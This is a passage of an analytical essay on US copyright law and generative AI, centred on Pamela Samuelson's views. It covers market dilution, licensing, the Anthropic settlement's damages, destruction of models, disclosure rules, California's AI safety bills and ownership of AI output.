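Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) have now attempted the kind of test she asked for. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, they ran AI detection on the full text of books and measured how the AI-generated titles affected other books. The publishers' brief quotes the study's main result, that revenue per book fell most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. The researchers say AI displaced revenue and top sales ranks through volume, without competing on quality.

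This is much stronger evidence than the articles about Amazon that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs relied on, and it makes Samuelson's 2025 statement that dilution had not happened look out of date. It wouldn't win our novelist's case by itself, because a pattern across genres doesn't show which model wrote the competing books, or how many of them would exist if developers had trained only on public-domain and licensed text. The publishers also cite an estimate that the number of e-books published each month has tripled since ChatGPT's release. That is weaker evidence because a count of new books doesn't show who lost sales, which is the same problem Samuelson sees in counting copies.

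The publishers' best legal argument rests on the text of section 107, which requires judges to consider the "effect" on the market and doesn't limit them to effects caused by similar-looking outputs. Substantial similarity is a test for infringement, they argue, and a judge who requires it under the fourth factor confuses the infringement claim with the fair use defence. The models in their case include StoryWriter, which its developers designed to read and write long fiction. Chhabria had suggested in a footnote that training a model to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, so StoryWriter may be a better target than Llama was.

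On the other side, Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm. If two romance writers each lost a fifth of their sales to AI-generated books, but the developer had trained on the work of only one, only that writer could sue, even though both suffered the same harm. Still, judges are supposed to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so the writer whose books were copied may not have to trace her losses to that copying.

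Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The Justice Department makes a similar point using the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. As Sag recounts it, the government argued that, on Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. I don't think she would have, because one writer doesn't flood a market, and Chhabria said that competition from a single new work would rarely be significant enough to matter. The worry about future technologies is harder to answer, because his rule depends on scale and he didn't say how much is too much.

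*Sega* is also a problem for the dilution theory. The copying in that case led to games that competed with Sega's own, and the court did not count that competition against the copier. Chhabria distinguished the case by reasoning that the new games gained nothing from Sega's creative expression, while a language model writes better because it has trained on other people's expression. So his view of market harm depends partly on the old argument over whether training uses expression or only extracts facts about it. A judge who accepts Samuelson's account of training as non-expressive has much less reason to accept dilution.

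### Lost licence fees and the circularity problem

A fair use defendant has, by definition, not paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as market harm, every plaintiff would win the fourth factor. Samuelson says courts have recognized that this circular argument is "kind of baloney". She thinks one of the most significant parts of *Bartz* is Alsup's conclusion that authors aren't entitled to control the licensing of their works as training data, though she doesn't know whether it would survive an appeal.

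Copyright owners reply that the licensing market already exists. They rely on the *Texaco* photocopying case, in which the court considered licensing markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Association of American Publishers lists deals with more than a dozen AI companies and services, including Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins and Meta's US$150 million deal with News Corp. The Copyright Alliance makes the same argument to Judge Stein in New York.

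Some of the deals cover search or showing current news to users, which is different from training. Sag argues that licences granting access to material, or bought to avoid a lawsuit, don't establish a broader market. The publishers also cite a forecast that the market for AI training data will grow from $7.47 billion to $52.4 billion in a decade. The forecast includes images, video and audio for industries such as carmaking and healthcare, so it is very weak evidence about the market for novels as training data.

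Even a thriving licensing market might not be enough to show harm. Chhabria held that losing fees for a *transformative* use is not a harm the law recognizes, whether or not anyone is paying them. He cited *Bill Graham Archives*, which, like *Texaco*, is a Second Circuit ruling that Stein has to follow. The licensing deals will therefore matter most if Stein finds that training isn't very transformative, because the copying would then look more like that of Texaco, whose researchers copied articles to read them.

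### Collective licensing as a compromise

Collective licensing is a middle way that would let developers train but pay the owners. One body would license many owners' works to developers for a fee and share out the money. "I see the attraction of the solution," Samuelson said in Colorado. "I just don't know how we get there."

She described four possible routes to licensing. Copyright owners could set up a voluntary scheme, which the Copyright Office and most industry groups prefer. Congress could impose a compulsory licence, but she considers it too dysfunctional to do so. The parties to a class action could agree on a licence as part of a settlement. Or a court could order one after finding infringement, though that licence would cover only the people in that case.

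Any licensing scheme would face the problem of determining who owns the rights. Almost everyone has posted something online, and there is often no reliable record of who owns it. For books, ownership may depend on each publishing contract. Samuelson says the general view is that authors hold any right to license training, while publishers hold the files that developers want. When Meta tried to buy licences, it found that publishers generally didn't have the rights, and only one gave it a price.

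The Copyright Clearance Center, which collects photocopying fees, now offers a collective licence for AI. Samuelson objects that it doesn't have the authors' rights it would need. Outside music, she says, the United States has little of the infrastructure for collective licensing that European countries have. Publishers and the Authors Guild also believe they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together.

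It would also be hard to decide how much to pay, because nobody has a good way to measure what one book adds to a model. Sending 50 cents, or even $50, to each of a vast number of people would also be very expensive. Some of Samuelson's European colleagues would avoid these problems by taxing AI services or having developers pay into a fund. One of them would let companies train on whatever they like and use the fund to subsidize authors. That would be much simpler to run, but the novelist might get nothing, since the money would support writing in general instead of paying her for the use of her books.

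Earlier American schemes have a poor record:

- A 1970s national commission hoped the Copyright Clearance Center would come to license nearly all photocopying. It never did.
- In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio tape machines and tapes, to be shared among copyright owners. The computer industry got hard drives excluded, and people soon had other ways to copy music.
- Google and the Authors Guild tried to settle the Google Books case with a collective licence, but the court rejected the settlement.
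- The Copyright Office later tried to create a similar licence for mass digitization and dropped the idea after negative responses.

Sag goes further than Samuelson. He states in his brief that "content licensing at internet scale is impossible". He accepts that collective licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songwriters through the collecting society ASCAP, but says it won't work for billions. He argues that the deals that make headlines cover a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need. The publishers call licensing "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable".

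Sag could be right about the web and the publishers right about books, since they are mostly talking about different things. About two-thirds of the training data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web pages, and it is hard to see how anyone could find and pay everyone who wrote those pages. Books are a much smaller and better-documented group. Chhabria thought publishers would soon negotiate the missing rights from their authors and license books in bulk, and recent deals suggest at least some of this is happening.

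Requiring licenses only for books would still affect competition. Samuelson worries that companies that trained before a licensing rule took effect would have gotten their data for free, while later entrants would have to pay. The publishers think licensing would help smaller firms by giving them access to material that only large companies can now assemble. Whether it would help them depends heavily on the price, which no one has set.

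It would also leave the people who wrote most web pages with nothing, just because they are hard to find. Samuelson is uncomfortable with that kind of reasoning. She told the Colorado audience that it was not very persuasive for a developer to argue that it could use billions of works for free because it had copied too many for a market to form, when someone who copied fewer would have to pay.

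## Choosing remedies and rules for AI

If a court finds that a developer infringed copyright by training a model, it still has to decide what the developer must pay or do. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (2024), Samuelson observed that commentators had given this question almost no attention. She reviewed the remedies plaintiffs requested in the 16 suits filed by then. Most were ordinary, but she thought three needed a closer look: statutory damages, the destruction of models, and court orders to set up a regulator for AI.

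### Damages and profits

A copyright owner who wins can recover the money she lost because of the infringement (her actual damages), plus any profits the defendant made from it that those damages don't already cover. Both are hard to prove when a novel was one of millions of works in the training data. The novelist may have lost only the sale of a single copy, and her book's share of a chatbot's profits is probably tiny. Samuelson thought the actual damages from training on works found online might be minuscule or zero, although plaintiffs argue that AI outputs reduce demand for the originals.

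American law lets the owner choose statutory damages instead. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The statute's only guidance is that the award should be "just", and either side can insist that a jury set the amount.

To qualify for statutory damages, an owner must generally have registered the copyright before the infringement began. Samuelson expected this rule to exclude most plaintiffs in the class actions, including some who had asked for statutory damages. *The New York Times*, Getty Images and the music publisher Concord register their works regularly, so they may qualify. The Authors Guild limited its proposed class against OpenAI to authors who had registered in time.

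Samuelson thinks courts can sensibly use statutory damages to approximate a loss that is too hard to prove, and can award a modest multiple of that loss against a reckless or wilful infringer. She found extremely large awards difficult to justify in the AI cases, because most training data came from the open internet. She warned that the sums plaintiffs were claiming could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

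### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims in *Bartz* is the best test of these numbers so far. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Judge Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Silicon Canals reports that her order covers 482,460 works, so the settlement comes to about $3,109 per work. The table compares that with what a jury could have awarded for the same works.

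| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
| --- | --- |
| $750 (legal minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic therefore agreed to pay about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some class members objected that this was too little. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the judge answered that a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also be risky for authors, because courts have repeatedly cited constitutional limits on enormous combined awards. In the order, the judge also described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases.

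The amount each claimant receives will differ a little from $3,109. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after fees and expenses, goes to people who filed claims. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works. That leaves roughly $3,175 for each claimed work before administrative costs, and authors often have to share this money with their publishers.

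Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files, so the list covers about 7% of them. If every file had been a separate, eligible work, the minimum award would have been $5.25 billion and the maximum just over $1 trillion. Authors could never have won those sums, because the files included duplicates and the class covered only books registered in time. Authors who didn't register got nothing from this settlement.

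The settlement of $3,109 per book looks high by Samuelson's standard of a modest multiple. If Anthropic could have bought each book for $20, the settlement is about 155 times the lost sale, and even the legal minimum is more than 37 times. Authors could reply that a sale price is the wrong measure for a company building a commercial library, though Alsup's complaint was that Anthropic should have bought the books.

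Samuelson had criticised statutory damages long before these cases. In *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law* (2009), she and Tara Wheatland called the United States an outlier for letting plaintiffs choose awards from such a wide range. They complained that awards are "frequently arbitrary, inconsistent, unprincipled and sometimes grossly excessive", and noted that Congress had meant the highest tier for "exceptional cases". They proposed principles that courts could apply under existing law, and suggested that Congress give courts more flexibility and reconsider whether the country needs statutory damages at all. A later survey by Samuelson, Hill and Wheatland found that only 24 of 177 countries had statutory damages, and that most of the 24 were developing or emerging economies.

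Congress has not taken up the main proposal, and the range of damages is the same as it was in 2009. The settlement supports part of the criticism, because the law allowed a jury to award anything from $362 million to $72.4 billion for the same conduct, with no guidance except that the amount be just. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it would win an appeal. But the final figure was near the bottom of the range, so the worst outcome Samuelson feared did not happen here.

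The settlement releases claims about Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works. Anthropic told the court that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, so Fortune (2026) was misleading when it described the money as payment for training Claude on pirated books. The company must destroy the pirated files and any copies that came from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence, but it can keep Claude. Authors can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything the company does in future.

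### Stopping a developer or destroying a model

An injunction orders a defendant to stop doing something. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent decision that courts also apply to copyright, a winning plaintiff must show four things to get one: she has suffered an injury that can't be repaired, money isn't an adequate remedy, the balance of hardships favours an order, and an order would not harm the public interest. A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must also show that she is likely to win. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee denied Concord and other music publishers such an injunction against Anthropic, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel explains in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*.

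Destruction is a more drastic remedy. US law lets a court order a defendant to destroy infringing copies and the materials used to make them. Four of the 16 complaints explicitly asked for the destruction of models. *The New York Times* made the broadest request, asking the court to destroy all "GPT or other LLM models" that incorporated its articles, although OpenAI and Microsoft were the only defendants.

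Samuelson said the threat to those two companies was "very real", but she gave several reasons why a court might refuse. The dataset and the model are separate, and sometimes different organisations make them. Copying works into a dataset could infringe even if the finished model does not. Courts have so far been unwilling to hold that a product infringes just because someone made infringing copies while developing it. Lawyers call that theory "fruit of the poisonous tree", after the rule about evidence that the police obtain illegally.

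An order may also be impossible to carry out in full. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as open source software, and the company cannot track down every copy others have downloaded. A court could still order it to delete its own copies and stop using the model. That would punish Stability, but a model trained partly on Getty's pictures would remain in wide use.

A judge doesn't have to order destruction even after finding infringement. Samuelson listed considerations that could weigh against it, including non-infringing works in the dataset, large investments in the model, and harm to the public. Sony argued public harm in the Betamax case. In her Silicon Flatirons keynote, Samuelson recalled that Sony's lawyer opened his Supreme Court argument by telling the justices that the plaintiffs wanted to take away 5 million households' video recorders. OpenAI could make a similar argument about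 a much larger number of users. The argument would be weaker if the company could retrain a comparable model without the plaintiffs' works, since users would then lose access only temporarily.

Samuelson's worry about university researchers applies to remedies too. The abstract of her November 2024 Stanford HAI talk, *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?*, describes the lawsuits' effects on academic research as "invisible to the courts". Researchers build on companies' models but aren't parties to the main suits. This may be less true now in New York, where Judge Stein has accepted dozens of amicus briefs on fair use. But a judge deciding whether to order a model destroyed would need different evidence, such as which laboratories depend on it and whether they could switch.

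The *Ross* case could produce an early ruling on destroying AI models, because Thomson Reuters asked for that remedy. Samuelson wrote in 2024 that she found Ross's fair use defence "quite persuasive" and that a win for Ross would leave remedies unresolved. Ross lost, but the company had already closed, so an order to destroy its model would be weak evidence of whether a judge would order the same for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

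### Whether a model is a copy

The case for destroying a model is much stronger if the model itself contains copies of the plaintiffs' works. Samuelson writes in her column that models generally contain no recognizable expression, apart from works they have memorized.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper explain why it is hard to say under copyright law whether a model contains copies of its training data. A model's weights, or parameters, store statistical relationships learned from that data. Some are strong enough for the model to generate a particular text almost word for word. But generation usually involves chance, so the same prompt may produce the text on one attempt and something else on the next. Whether information that only might reproduce a work is a copy of it is a new question for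 copyright law.

Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely use a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work from it. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley used to represent defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but he had no clients as of July 2026.

Two European courts reached different results in November 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of the works used to train it. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. In London, a judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. These results may be consistent under the functional test, since only the Munich plaintiffs had found outputs that closely resembled their works. No American court has decided the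 issue, which is still pending in *Andersen*.

The test would also give different results for different works. The same model might contain a copy of a famous poem that appears on thousands of websites but no copy of an obscure novel. This mostly supports Samuelson's general statement about models but leaves room for exceptions. If only a few works were recoverable, a request to destroy the whole model would also seem excessive, and a judge might prefer to award damages for those works or order the developer to block them.

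A filter that stops a chatbot from printing a book makes the book harder to extract but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If courts consider the filter when deciding whether the model is an infringing copy, a developer could avoid that finding simply by adding a filter. If courts ignore it, they could find a copy that no ordinary user can see. Even a model that isn't a copy could be at risk of destruction if a court treats it as equipment for making infringing copies, which the destruction rule also covers.

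### Disclosure and labelling

One complaint against Alphabet asked the court for an "AI Council" of thought leaders that would approve uses of Google's AI products in advance, along with ethical protocols, security requirements and a compensation fund. Samuelson responded "good luck with that" and said legislatures should create regulatory systems of this kind.

The US Copyright Office asked in August 2023 what Congress should do, and received about 10,000 comments. Samuelson submitted one with Sag and Sprigman. Her March 2024 column, *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI*, summarises their comment and a selection of others. She had read fewer than 100, mostly from people and organisations she knew, so the column isn't a survey of opinion.

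Copyright owners wanted developers to keep detailed records of their training data and let owners inspect them. Without access to such records, an author has little way of knowing whether a company trained a model on her book. In her complaint, the comedian Sarah Silverman inferred that OpenAI had used her book from ChatGPT's ability to summarise it in detail, which is fairly weak evidence since the internet has many summaries of books.

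Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman raised four difficulties with a disclosure rule. Researchers may know only that a work was at a certain web address on a certain date. Finding the title, owner and licensing history of every item would be expensive. Nobody had said how much effort would be enough. And collecting details about the people who wrote the material could conflict with privacy laws.

These objections are strong for web pages but much weaker for books. In the Anthropic case, the plaintiffs' lawyers compiled the list of works from the 7 million files the company handed over, and the settlement administrator reached rights holders for 99.5% of those works. Registered books are the easiest case, and the process took a lawsuit and a lot of money. Still, the result suggests that requiring developers to disclose the books they use would be practical, even if requiring them to disclose every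 blog post would not.

The three professors wanted each labelling rule to serve a specific purpose. Software makes significant aesthetic choices in an iPhone portrait photograph, but they saw no obvious reason for consumers to want a label on it. But readers of a news report that shows the Pope in a white puffy jacket need to know that the event never happened, whatever tool produced the picture. So the professors supported disclosure of manipulated content in some contexts and opposed a general label for anything made with AI.

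Governments have since acted on both questions. California's governor signed two laws in 2024, according to the law firm Linklaters. One requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training datasets, and the other covers AI-generated content from providers with more than a million monthly users. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. These disclosure laws do not require a list of every work and its owner, so they avoid the worst burdens the professors predicted but leave an individual novelist unsure whether a company used her book.

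Samuelson advised the Copyright Office to be wary of taking sides on fair use, because courts decide it on detailed facts that the comments it had received didn't include. The Office took a position anyway in its May 2025 training report. The next day, President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, who challenged the dismissal in court.

The Authors Guild (2023) attacked the professors' comment along with those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It said the relationships between words, which the companies claimed were all they used, are "exactly what written expression is". That is true of the order of words in a particular novel, which is why memorization matters, but it is less convincing for a pattern that appears across a million books, because no single author created it.

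### Safety rules

Samuelson has written less about AI safety. Her March 2025 column, *California's AI Act Vetoed*, is about SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down. The bill also required independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation could have cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on the model.

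Most of the column describes the arguments on each side. Supporters, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, thought developers were in the best position to prevent disasters. Opponents said the bill would hurt open models, and that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

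Samuelson gives her own opinion only at the end, where she calls the fear that AI will take over because nobody installed a kill switch "implausible". She says legislation should be based on evidence of actual or imminent harm. She would prefer national rules on risks to national security, but she expected the Trump administration to give these risks less attention than its predecessor had, so she thought California might have to lead.

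Samuelson applies a similar standard of evidence to market dilution, where it works fairly well because researchers can measure book sales and a court that waits a few years can still compensate authors. It works less well for a rare disaster, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Newsom accepted that point even as he vetoed the bill, saying it would be unwise to wait for a catastrophe. Samuelson doesn't explain why she finds loss of control implausible, which is a significant gap when she names several leading researchers who disagree.

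California took the lead in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It relies mainly on disclosure and leaves out the shutdown requirement.

### Who owns what AI produces

Samuelson has worked on the question of who should own computer-generated works since the 1980s. Grimmelmann's *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016) cites her 1986 article *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* among the early writing on the subject. In a July 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she wrote that, as she had argued elsewhere, if anyone needs to own the rights in a computer's output, it should be the user who generated it.

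Samuelson's reasons are practical. The user has the output, sees that it might be worth something, and is usually best placed to sell it. The user has often edited or rearranged it, and has already paid the software's owner for the right to generate things. She also makes a useful comparison with books supposedly dictated by spirits. In a 1927 English case, a defendant argued that a ghost had written the text he copied, but the court gave the copyright to the medium because she had put the ghost's message into English.

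In the United States, by contrast, the Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated material because it has no human author. Stephen Thaler challenged that policy after the Office rejected an image made by his Creativity Machine program. He lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, according to an article reposted on Currier's copyright blog. A person can still hold copyright in what she adds. The law firm Bilzin Sumberg (2026) says the test is how much creative control she had over the expression, and that applicants must disclose any AI-generated content.

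Samuelson's July 2025 column, *AI Authorship Revisited*, mostly explains the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Office decided that even a detailed prompt doesn't give the user enough control to count as the author, because the same prompt can produce different results each time. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed Midjourney a drawing of a woman's face with roses, and Midjourney added colours and realistic features. In the Office's view, Kashtanova owns only the parts of the drawing that remain visible.

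The column neither renews nor withdraws her argument for giving rights to users. Her 2020 proposal was conditional, so it is compatible with a rule that nobody owns the output. Samuelson points out that the Copyright Office usually can't tell whether a person or a machine made something. Thaler could easily have registered his picture if he hadn't said where it came from. This weakens her later argument that the lack of copyright will help human novelists compete, because someone selling AI-generated romances can register them too by not disclosing how they were written.
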